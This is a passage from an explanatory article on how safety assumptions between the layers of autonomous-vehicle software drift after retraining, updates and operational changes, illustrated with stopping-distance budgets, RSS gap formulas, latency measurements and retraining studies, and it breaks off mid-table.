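# How safety assumptions in autonomous systems fail after retraining, software updates and operational changes

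## What is a safety assumption in an autonomy stack?

An autonomous system is a machine that can operate without a human controlling it, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot. Engineers build these machines in layers that gather data about the surroundings, interpret the data, choose what to do and carry out the choice. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, in which each action can change the surroundings that the machine senses next. The autonomy stack consists of all these layers, the computers they run on and the people who support them.

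Nobody can design one layer of an autonomy stack without assuming things about the others. The team that writes the planner assumes that the brakes will deliver a certain deceleration, and the team that tunes the pedestrian detector assumes that the cameras point where they pointed last year. These are safety assumptions. If they hold, they hold for a particular model, particular hardware and a particular place, all of which developers keep changing. Retraining a model, fitting a new camera or opening in a colder city can make a true assumption false. Assumption drift occurs when a recorded or unspoken assumption becomes false, changes meaning or becomes more important to safety while its wording stays the same.

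### The layers

The seven layers below fit most driverless cars and, with small changes, most drones and robots. The assumptions in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Layer | What it does | A typical assumption about another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) measure the surroundings | The computing platform reads out every measurement before the next one overwrites it |
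| Perception | Turns measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds | The sensors sit exactly where they sat at calibration |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds | Perception does not swap the identities of two pedestrians who cross paths |
| Planning | Chooses a path and a speed | Control can stop the vehicle within a stated distance |
| Control | Turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands | Planning never asks for a turn that the tyres cannot hold |
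| Computing platform | Runs the software of the other layers | Perception stays within its share of processor time |
| Remote staff | People who answer the vehicle's requests for help | Planning has brought the vehicle to a safe stop before the request arrives |

Saying that a layer "assumes" something means only that its designers built it as if that thing were true. The assumption may not appear anywhere in the code. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source driving platforms such as Apollo and Autoware as loosely coupled components joined by well-defined message interfaces. Such an interface can require an object's distance to be sent as a number in metres, but this format doesn't specify how often the number is wrong in heavy rain.

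Even a single reading can depend on assumptions. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a barometer measures air pressure and software derives altitude from it, typically after correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. A downstream planner receives only the altitude, which doesn't show whether the correction suited the current weather.

### How correct software can still fail

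Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, and in the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave it an exact account of where assumptions sit. (Zave sums up their position by calling the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.) They separate three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a short glossary, takes from their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge, K, describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, is a property that programmers can implement directly. In the notation of *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), the three relate like this:

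K, S ⊢ R

R follows from K and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E, for "environment", in place of K and adds the strict condition that R must be deducible from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. K must therefore contain everything the deduction needs that S does not supply.

K is unavoidable because the machine cannot directly sense or control most of what R describes. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a visitor entering. Locking the barrier prevents entry because of two facts about the turnstile. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked.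 If the second fact stops being true, for example because the lock has worn, visitors can enter without paying even though the software has no bug.

Jackson's 1997 paper gives the example of a lift whose floor sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The software then cuts the motor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor. In a hypothetical extension of this example, a mechanic fits a different brake and the car coasts 11 inches, so it stops 2.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. The software still cut the motor at the prescribed moment, so S holds, but the coasting distance in K is now false and R fails. Any test that compares the software with S passes both before and after the change.

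A part of the machine that looks irrelevant can also make an assumption false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to set off. No sensor detects what the driver wants, so the software releases the brake when the motor speeds up. This works only if the motor speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator, and people press it only to set off. When the air conditioning starts on a hot day, the motor speeds up and the handbrake releases. Someone who studied only the handbrake would have had no reason to consider the air conditioning.

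*Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), says that reliable components are usually not enough to make a system safe, because accidents often follow from incorrect assumptions, use beyond the specified scenario, or unanticipated interactions between parts that each work as specified. Teaching slides from CMU use the example of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that crashed while landing at Warsaw. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and should be available only on the ground. The software took the aircraft to be on the ground if sensors registered 6.3 tons on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the crash might be explained by the designers' implicit assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway, which fails when tyres skim over standing water. On this reading, the crash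 did not involve drift, because the assumption had always been wrong for wet runways. Drift can also make a once-correct assumption wrong.

In Jackson's account, "machine" and "environment" are relative terms, so the relation can be applied to each layer of a stack. For the programmers of an operating system's kernel, the rest of the same computer is environment. Likewise, for the people who write a planner, the brakes, the perception model and the remote staff all belong to K. A safety assumption is therefore a statement that a safety argument relies on but that the layer relying on it does not itself ensure. A layer's guarantee is what it is required to deliver if its own assumptions hold, and one layer's guarantee is often another layer's assumption. An assume-guarantee contract lists a layer's assumptions and guarantees in checkable form.

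Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties that always hold, such as laws of nature, from two kinds of assumption that may not. An expectation prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as a driver pressing the accelerator when they want to start. A domain hypothesis describes conditions, for instance that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. He adds that assumptions tend to be more volatile as the world around the machine evolves. Most entries in the right-hand column of the table above are expectations of other layers.

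The relation fits learned components less well because it needs an S, and according to the CMU chapter, a machine-learned model has no meaningful functional specification. Nobody can write down what makes an image contain a pedestrian. Developers instead measure performance on test data, and the result depends on which data they use. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a learned pedestrian detector joined to a fixed braking rule. In a driving simulator, they varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. The car failed to brake properly in cases that included children who appeared small in the image, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They describe a system that satisfies R under the domain assumptions D but violates it under another admissible set of conditions, D′, with S unchanged. The experiment was a simplified simulation and gives no failure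 rate for real roads, but it shows that the same braking rule can work in some conditions and fail in others.

### Safety cases, operating limits and what nobody wrote down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument breaks one large claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe in this city") into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, an analysis or a record from service. Every level of the argument relies on assumptions, and the case holds only for the stated environment. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically identical in a factory and in a retirement home, but the hazards differ.

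For road vehicles, that environment is usually described by the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Bennaceur and colleagues took the detector's failures in extreme fog, unlike its failures with children, as a sign that the domain assumptions needed tighter limits. Tightening them is a legitimate repair as long as the vehicle can detect when fog has set in. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed practitioners who often rely on ODDs when they cannot specify requirements up front. The practitioners reported difficulty detecting that a vehicle has left its ODD, as well as breaking requirements down and tracing them.

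The ODD covers only part of K. It can set a limit such as "no speeds above 50 km/h", but it does not normally specify that a detector's score of 0.9 means what the planner's designers took it to mean, or that a remote operator is awake. Assumptions about other layers have to be recorded elsewhere, in interface documents or hazard analyses, but many are not written down.

A stated assumption can still be false, but a reviewer can find it and question it. An unstated one appears in no document, so a reviewer has nothing to question when something changes. The assumption about the wheels at Warsaw seems to have been unstated. Better discipline reduces the number of unstated assumptions but can't eliminate them because, as Jackson explains, an unbounded collection of considerations may bear on any general statement about the physical world. Bennaceur and colleagues likewise don't claim that their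 search is complete. It covers only the conditions that someone has already made explicit, though its failures can reveal missing assumptions.

### Three forms of drift

It helps to sort assumption drift into three forms. The sorting is a working one and comes from no standard.

1. The assumption becomes false. *A warehouse fits its robots with harder tyres, and the planner goes on allowing one metre for a stop that now takes a metre and a half.*
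2. The same word or number comes to mean something else. *A new camera driver fills the "timestamp" field with the moment the image reached the computer, where the old driver gave the moment the shutter opened.*
3. More comes to depend on the assumption. *Remote staff answer late once in a thousand calls, and a company that used to send them ten parking questions a day now sends them two thousand questions about broken traffic lights.*

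The lift with the new brake is an example of the first form, which doesn't need an outside cause. Jackson points out that installing a system almost always changes its environment, and that the effects on traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. A statement about how pedestrians behave can be true until driverless cars become common and change that behavior.

When a term's meaning changes, the sentence in K still looks true, since every image does have a timestamp. But the link between the term and the thing it stands for has changed. Jackson and Zave call that link a designation, an informal description by which people recognise the phenomenon that a formal term denotes. Logically, this is the same as the first form, because the statement in its old sense is now false. Separating the two is still useful in practice because a check that the field is present and contains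 a plausible time will pass.

The relation K, S ⊢ R cannot represent the third form. In the example, the remote staff are as punctual as before, but calls have risen from ten a day to two thousand. Late answers have therefore risen from about one every hundred days to two a day, and they now occur at junctions instead of in parking bays. The drift is visible only if the argument includes frequencies and consequences. Van Lamsweerde concedes that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated when requirements take the form "in at least X% of the cases", and that little support is available for handling them.

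### What sets drift off, and what it is not

Four kinds of change matter here. Retraining gives a learned model new parameters, usually from new data. A software update changes code anywhere in the stack (the school bus recall at Waymo, the robotaxi operator, falls in this category). A hardware or platform change replaces a sensor, a computer or the vehicle that carries them. An operational change affects where, when or how much the machine works, or how many people support it, but not the machine itself. Retraining and software updates change the S of one layer, which is part of K for the neighbouring layers. New hardware can do the same, and can also change physical facts such as stopping distance. An operational change alters K directly.

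A component fault, by contrast, occurs when a part fails to do what its own specification requires, such as when a camera dies or a programmer's error makes a function return the wrong value. Jackson cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as a case of relatively straightforward programming errors, and contrasts it with systems whose software satisfies its specification but whose results may still be disastrous. The two problems can overlap, since a dead camera also falsifies the perception system's assumptions about its sensors. But drift can occur while every part meets its specification, so an engineer who inspects the parts one at a time may find nothing wrong.

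Data drift, a change in the inputs that a model receives, overlaps with assumption drift more than faults do. The first snow of winter is data drift, and it also falsifies an assumption if the safety case relied on clear roads. When a city's taxi firms repaint their cars, the images change too, but the detector may find the cars as well as before. An assumption can also fail without data drift. In the timestamp example, the images reaching the detector are identical after the camera driver is replaced, so software that compares them with the training data has nothing to flag, but the vehicle places a moving cyclist where she was a fraction of a second ago.

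## How do assumptions about sensing, computing and braking add up?

By the time a vehicle's brakes begin to act on a camera image, the vehicle has travelled some way beyond the place where the camera took it. Whether this matters depends on how far ahead the vehicle can detect things, how fast it is going and how hard it can brake, and a different team usually looks after each of these. The simplest case is a vehicle that has to stop for a stationary obstacle, such as a ladder that has fallen off a lorry. It needs a distance of

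d = v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t is the response time between the obstacle coming into detection range and the brakes taking effect, and b is the deceleration under braking. The vehicle covers v·t before it starts to slow down and v²/(2b) while slowing down. It stops in time only if its detection range is longer than d.

### Four changes that each pass their own test

Suppose a vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), responds in 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² and reliably detects obstacles 60 m away. It travels 10 m before braking and 33.3 m while braking, so it stops with 16.7 m to spare. Over the following year, four teams each change one number. All values here, including the pass marks, are illustrative.

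| Change | Who makes it | The team's own test | Distance needed | Detection range | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 43.3 m | 60 m | 16.7 m |
| Response time rises to 0.7 s | The computing team runs another model on the same computer | Response within 0.8 s | 47.3 m | 60 m | 12.7 m |
| Braking falls to 5 m/s² | The vehicle team fits longer-lasting tyres | At least 4.5 m/s² | 54.0 m | 60 m | 6.0 m |
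| Reliable range falls to 55 m | The perception team retrains the detector | Fewer missed objects overall, and a range of at least 50 m | 54.0 m | 55 m | 1.0 m |
| Speed limit of the service rises to 22 m/s | The operations team opens faster roads | Within the legal limit | 63.8 m | 55 m | 8.8 m short |

The vehicle now brakes for the ladder and still hits it at about 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. Nobody has touched the emergency-braking code.

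Each change was reasonable and, on its own, would have left at least 8.7 m to spare. A reviewer who checked the changes in pairs would also have passed them all, since the worst pair (weaker braking and higher speed) leaves 0.6 m. The margin is used up only when at least three changes are combined, including the higher speed.

The operations team's mistake is the most understandable. On the original figures, the vehicle could stop within 60 m from any speed up to 24 m/s, so a limit of 22 m/s looks conservative. After the first three changes, the highest safe speed is 20.2 m/s, but the safety case may still list 24 m/s.

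The four effects also interact. Measured separately against the starting point, they reduce the margin by a total of 23.7 m, but together they reduce it by 25.5 m. Raising the speed to 22 m/s reduces the margin by 8 m with the original brakes and response time, and by 9.8 m with the new ones. The operations team therefore can't calculate the effect of its own change without knowing what the other teams have changed.

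A shared budget, meaning the same inequality recalculated whenever one of its numbers changes, would have caught this. Separate limits for each team also work, but only if someone derives them together. For example, a speed of at most 20 m/s, a response within 0.7 s, braking of at least 5 m/s² and a range of at least 55 m are compatible, with 1 m to spare. Under the table's pass marks, however, a vehicle that only just met the first three at 22 m/s would need a detection range of 71.4 m, while the permitted range is 50 m.

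A test of one layer can take the budget into account. *LSM* (2024), a metric for lane detection, compares the distance at which a detector finds the lane boundaries with the emergency stopping distance plus 10%. A similar rule for the retrained obstacle detector above would require 47.7 m with the original response time and brakes, which the detector would meet, but 59.4 m with the current values, which it would not. The perception team therefore needs the other teams' latest response time and braking figures to run its test properly.

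A similar calculation applies to drones, although they usually dodge an obstacle instead of stopping. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), evasion time replaces braking time, and each extra metre of detection range raises the permissible closing speed by 1/(response time + evasion time). If the obstacle is flying towards the drone, its speed adds to the closing speed, so the drone has to fly more slowly.

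### Following another car

A vehicle behind a moving car needs less room than one approaching a ladder, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. How much less depends on how hard the other driver brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed an answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For two cars driving in the same direction, RSS sets the minimum gap at

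d_min = [ v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake) ]₊

The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car, here the autonomous one | Its own measurement |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | The rear car's perception |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | Its own stack |
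| a_max,accel | The most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | Its own planning and control |
| a_min,brake | The least braking the rear car then applies until it stops | Its own brakes and tyres, and the road |
| a_max,brake | The hardest the front car will brake | An assumption about another road user |

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as a_max,brake allows while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car responds only after ρ. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance in the ladder example.

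Only a_max,brake is a number chosen to describe another driver's behaviour, though this part of the model also assumes that the front car never rolls backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors say that the rear car can't know what brakes the front car has, and that their proof of safety fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They want regulators to set reasonable values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, states more generally that nobody can ensure future safety without some assumption about how other vehicles behave. The assumption about the front car's braking could also become wrong over time. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists after-market brakes and tyres, and even the driver's leg strength, among the things that can make a car stop harder than expected.

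Subtracting the front car's stopping distance makes the safe gap more sensitive to the autonomous car's response time and braking rate. In this example, again with illustrative values, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the autonomous car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². With ρ at 0.5 s and a_min,brake at 6 m/s², the safe gap is 22 m. Changing those two values to 0.7 s and 5 m/s², as in the table of changes, increases the gap by 60%, to 35.3 m. The same two changes increased the distance needed to stop for the ladder by only 25%.

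Better brakes can also cause problems. The original derivation assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, so the two cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. Koopman and his co-authors found that a rear car with stronger brakes can satisfy the formula and still collide partway through the manoeuvre. Its calculated stopping point is safely behind the front car's, but it would hit the front car before getting there. They add a correction for cases where the rear car brakes better and is still the faster of the two when the response time ends. A team that upgrades the brakes and only updates the braking figure could therefore be using the formula under conditions its proof doesn't cover.

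### Nearly every layer contributes to the response time

Speed and braking have fairly obvious owners, but response time doesn't. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, break it down as

t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

A vehicle's reaction time includes the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time for perception, prediction and planning, and any time a frame sits idle, for instance because the computer is still processing an earlier one. In tests of Apollo, computing took 73.73 milliseconds (ms) on average and 203.16 ms at worst. It took longer in heavier traffic, when the vehicle also tends to have the least time to react.

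Even this sum can omit the time needed to confirm a detection. To avoid tracking false detections, driving software often ignores a new object until the detector has found it in several recent frames. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) counts detection delay as part of the total and notes that this delay varies with the model's accuracy and detection thresholds. If a retrained detector needs one more frame to confirm an obstacle, then at ten frames a second the response time grows by 0.1 s, or 2 m of travel at 20 m/s. The perception team controls part of t as well as the detection range, but may report only the range.

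Message passing between programs can take longer than the programs themselves. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports a mean of 521.91 ms from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, of which message passing took 369.45 ms. The 0.5 s in the ladder example is therefore not especially pessimistic. He and Shi estimate that using their faster method in every time-critical module would reduce the mean to 290.26 ms and shorten an emergency stop from 64 km/h by 4.14 m. Liu et al., by contrast, found that message passing took negligible time in Apollo, so a team can't safely assume that one platform's breakdown of response time applies to another.

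Small software changes also affect these numbers. *ROS 2 Agnocast* (2025) reports that replacing the messaging method for a single stream of lidar data in Autoware reduced average preprocessing time from 64.5 to 54.5 ms and the maximum from 99.5 to 74.3 ms. An equally small change could increase these times.

A system's response time can change with its surroundings even when its software stays the same. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured average times of 116 ms for 3D obstacle detection in Apollo and 128.1 ms in Autoware, and the times rose with the number of detections. They then had Autoware change lanes in a simulator, and it succeeded with eight other vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. When they added four more, the share of frames that took over 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes. The detector was as accurate as before, but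 the system dropped the late frames, so the tracker lost some vehicles and treated them as new ones with no history. Prediction got worse, and planning kept restarting. This was one demonstration, and the car didn't hit anything, but a test of detection accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Because response times vary so much, someone has to choose which value to use in the budget. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz studied a car that can hand its planning to a nearby server over a wireless network (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). From 500 simulation runs, they took the time that 99% of responses stayed within, which was 0.319 s with planning on board and 0.450 s with planning on the server. The simulation left out sensor and object-detection time, which they had to add for their real test car. The car in effect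 recalculates a shared budget as it drives, because it may use the server only while its gap to other vehicles is safe under RSS at the slower response time, or while it can still switch back to its own planner in time.

They defend the 99% figure by arguing that a stack running ten times a second would exceed it about once every ten seconds, and that the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, would very likely be on time. This argument holds if slow cycles are isolated. If heavy traffic causes them, as the Apollo measurements suggest, a slow cycle is more likely to be followed by another. A team using a percentile should therefore also check how many late responses come in a row.

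Many research efforts aim to make driving software run on time. The survey *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that each effort improves timing at a single layer, and that no combination of them yet fully guarantees the safety of the whole system.

### How cautious should the numbers be?

Using the worst plausible value for every parameter would cover all this variation, but it can make the safe distance too long to be useful. Koopman and his co-authors calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s. The results ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with strong brakes behind one with weak brakes, to 727.2 m, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. People would not accept a car that left a 727 m gap on a dry summer's day. *ScenePilot* (2026) similarly describes RSS distances as conservative, and notes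 that in near misses they can exceed what the car needs to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors accept this trade-off between caution and usefulness, noting that if a_max,brake were set to infinity, a car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still.

Koopman's team would divide the ODD into many small parts, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own worst case. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the distance continuously. It ties braking to the reported road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and with poor visibility. Both let a vehicle drive normally in good conditions, but both add the assumption that the vehicle can identify its conditions correctly. A vehicle that mistakes an icy road for a dry one may leave too little distance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction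 coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Braking at 6 m/s² on a level road takes a coefficient of about 0.61, so the ladder example assumed a dry road. At 0.3, the vehicle in that example would need 78 m.

Another objection to worst-case budgets, that the worst values rarely coincide, is a good reason to relax the budgets only if the values are independent. Often they aren't. Heavy rain, for example, can shorten detection range and lengthen braking distance at the same time. Koopman and his co-authors also decline to use probability distributions in the RSS equations, because doing so could lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

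Detection range is the hardest number to defend because detectors have no sharp cutoff at a given distance, such as 60 m. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) analyses a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its neural network detects it. Such an analysis gives a probability of stopping in time, rather than a distance in metres like the budget.

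The spare metres still matter because they allow for missed frames. Suppose the detector examines ten frames a second and finds the ladder in nine frames out of ten once it is in range. At 20 m/s the vehicle moves 2 m between frames. With the original 16.7 m to spare, it fails to stop in time only if the detector misses nine frames in a row, which would happen once in a billion approaches if each miss were independent. With the 1 m left after the first three changes, a single missed frame is enough, and that happens once in ten approaches. The real failure rate with 16.7 m to spare would be far higher than one in a billion, because a detector that doesn't recognise a ladder lying at an odd angle in one frame will probably not recognise it in the next.

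## What does retraining a model change for the modules that use its output?

Retraining a detector usually changes more than its detection range. Range matters most in the stopping-distance budget, but other modules also depend on how high the detector's confidence scores tend to be, which objects it misses, and how many frames in a row it misses them. New training data can shift all of these, and the perception team may be monitoring only one.

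In a 2015 paper on maintaining machine-learning systems, Sculley and colleagues summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) attribute it to learned models having no specification, so developers fit the next module to whatever outputs a model happens to produce. Wu and colleagues call this dependence "entanglement".

Entanglement also affects testing. A tracker links the objects a detector finds from frame to frame, so a new detector changes the tracker's inputs even if the team tests the tracker on the same recorded drives every year.

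### The same score with a different meaning

A detector attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each object it reports. Suppose the planner discards objects that score below 0.7, a threshold someone chose using the old detector's scores. Suppose also that retraining moves the scores closer to 0.5 by dividing ln(s/(1−s)), where s is the old score, by 1.5.

| Score from the old detector | Score from the new detector | Effect at a threshold of 0.7 |
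|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | Still reaches the planner |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | Still reaches the planner |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | No longer reaches the planner |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | Ignored before and after |

The planner no longer receives any object that used to score between 0.70 and 0.78. If a pedestrian's score used to rise from 0.70 at 60 m to 0.78 at 52 m, the vehicle has lost 8 m of usable detection range.

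A score of 0.7 now indicates stronger evidence than it did before retraining, although the score's name and range are the same. The perception team's benchmark may not show this change, because average precision, a common measure for detectors, depends on how the scores rank the detections, and that ranking has not changed.

Lowering the threshold to 0.64 would restore this planner's old behaviour exactly, but a module that uses the score as a weight, or compares it with a second detector's score, needs its own correction. Correcting the scores before the detector outputs them is usually cleaner. Real retraining also changes the ranking of some objects, and then no single threshold restores the old set of objects above it.

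### The same number of errors in different places

Suppose 100 pedestrians each appear in ten frames. The old detector misses each of them in one frame. The retrained one finds 90 of them in every frame and never finds the other ten. Both detect 900 of the 1,000 appearances, so their average accuracy is identical. A tracker that can bridge gaps of up to three frames can follow all 100 pedestrians with the old detector but only 90 with the retrained one.

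Retraining can also make a model fail on the same inputs as another module. For example, a vehicle might report an object if either its camera detector or its lidar detector finds it. If the camera detector misses 6% of objects and the lidar detector misses a different 5%, the vehicle misses none. Retraining might cut the camera detector's misses to 4%, but if the lidar detector misses all of those objects too, the vehicle now misses 4% of objects even though its camera detector has improved.

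Wu and colleagues show that retraining the downstream module as well doesn't always solve the problem. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes one model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new inputs. This can happen when the improved model comes to duplicate another model, as in the camera and lidar example, and information that only the old version supplied is lost. In another case, a model that separates cats from dogs improves by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description, which a downstream model can't use to tell breeds apart. The downstream model may also be too simple to use better inputs, or have too little training data to learn how.

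Most of these cases are small constructed problems, although Wu and colleagues also report the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. They accept that upstream improvements often help downstream, but argue that nobody can assume this without testing the modules together.

### Do end-to-end systems avoid the problem?

An end-to-end driving system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions with few hand-designed interfaces in between. It may have no object list or threshold, but it can still have interface assumptions that retraining could break.

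Developers often prefer not to retrain the whole driving network together. They may want to retrain perception for a new camera but keep the policy, the part that chooses driving actions, because the policy is expensive to retrain and revalidate. The interface between the two is then the latent representation, a list of numbers that perception passes to the policy.

Ordinary training doesn't fix what each number in a model's output stands for. Suppose a perception model outputs a list of numbers z, and a decoder multiplies z by a matrix W as the first step in producing a correct map of the road. Another model could output Az, where A is any invertible matrix, and its decoder could use WA⁻¹ instead of W. The map would be identical because WA⁻¹Az = Wz. Two training runs from different random starting points can therefore produce equally good models whose numbers don't correspond position by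 position, and a policy trained on one model's output won't work correctly with the other's.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured how replacing a perception model affects a driving policy trained on the old model's output. The perception model compresses camera and lidar data into a latent representation, and the policy, trained by reinforcement learning, acts on it. They tested the old policy with the new perception model in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane.

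They also tried to repair the interface with a "stitcher", a small adapter that converts the new representation into the old one. The linear version is a matrix and an offset, fitted by least squares to 2,048 pairs of old and new representations of the same scenes. The convolutional version applies the same small learned transformation at every position of the feature map. To train this version, they froze the new perception model and the old decoder, then adjusted only the stitcher until the decoder's output matched the labels. With the original perception model, the driving score was 98.58.

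| What differed in the new perception model | No repair | Policy retrained from scratch | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting point | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Number and position of the sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real street data instead of simulated data | 34.76 | 35.10 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

The top row is the best evidence that end-to-end systems can have interface assumptions. The new model had the same design, training data and type of labels as the old one. With its own decoder, its maps scored 0.586 for overlap with the true map, where 1 is perfect, which is close to the old model's 0.593. With the old model's decoder, they scored 0.203. The new perception model would have passed a test on its own, but the car would then have completed about half its route on average.

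In the bottom row, stitching does far better than retraining, but the comparison isn't quite even. The model trained on real streets scored only 0.178 in the simulator even with its own decoder, and retraining the policy did not change that model's poor features. The convolutional stitcher was trained on labelled simulator data and raised the map score to 0.499, so it may have adapted the features to the simulator as well as translating them.

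According to the study's abstract, stitching in this hardest case kept over 91% of the original driving score and cut adaptation time from 22.18 hours to 0.91 hours. The 91% does come from the switch to real street data (89.88 against an original 98.58), but the times come from the test with different sensors. In that test, the system scored 97.56 after retraining and 91.19, or 92.5% of the original score, after stitching. Retraining also needed 70,000 more steps of driving in the simulator, while stitching needed none.

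That trade-off is good for a research team, but whether it is good enough for a vehicle in service depends on why the score fell. A composite score can fall because of collisions or because the car stopped short. Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested driving in only one type of scenario. The linear stitcher needs both perception models to process the same scenes, which is easy in a simulator. After a real sensor change, this would probably require a vehicle that carries both the old and new sensors.

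So end-to-end systems have interface assumptions if their developers update them in parts. These assumptions are harder to write down than a threshold of 0.7, because no engineer chose what the numbers passed between the parts mean. Even a network retrained as a whole relies on assumptions about its sensors, brakes and remote staff.

### Scenarios lost and scenarios gained

An update can improve a model's average and still break cases that used to work. Research on image classifiers in the early 2020s called these cases negative flips: the old model got them right and the updated model gets them wrong. If an update loses L cases and gains G out of n, then

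change in accuracy = (G − L)/n

The change in average accuracy after retraining depends only on the difference between the number of cases the model newly gets right and the number it newly gets wrong. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 test cases rises from 95% to 96%. The new model may have corrected 100 of the old model's errors and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 400 new ones. In the second case, an operations team may still be sending vehicles through a junction it opened because the old model handled it well, even though the new model fails there.

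Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted such losses for planners in *Continual Drive*. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, starts with a planner that stands in for the deployed version, retrains it on seven groups of driving scenarios in turn, and compares the result with the starting point. They used two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and real driving logs from the public nuPlan dataset. For each planner, they ran four retraining methods in the original order with two random seeds and once in reverse order, which gave 12 runs per planner and 24 in all.

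Each planner was tested in two ways. Open-loop testing compares outputs with recorded data, in this case by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Closed-loop testing lets the planner's actions change what happens next. If a planner keeps choosing a path 20 cm to the left of the human's, open-loop testing records a small error each time. In closed-loop testing, the car follows that path, so the next plan starts from a position the human driver was never in.

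For PlanTF, the open-loop and closed-loop tests gave conflicting evidence about whether to release the update. The final planner had a lower open-loop error than the deployed version in 6 of 12 runs, but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. In one run, the average open-loop error improved from 3.56 to 3.03 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Some of the individual falls could be due to chance, but the average fall across the 12 runs was 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.228.

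Li, Mao and colleagues also counted passes and failures on 56 closed-loop, 20-second scenarios. A planner passes if it causes no collision, stays on the road, goes in the right direction and makes a minimum amount of progress. The table shows the results of the main run for each method. Adapters are small trainable additions to a network whose other parameters stay fixed. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the training data, and gradient projection restricts training steps that would disturb what the model learned from those groups.

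| Planner and method | Closed-loop score after updates | Scenarios lost | Scenarios gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF** (deployed version: 0.528, 32 passes) | | | |
| All parameters retrained | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
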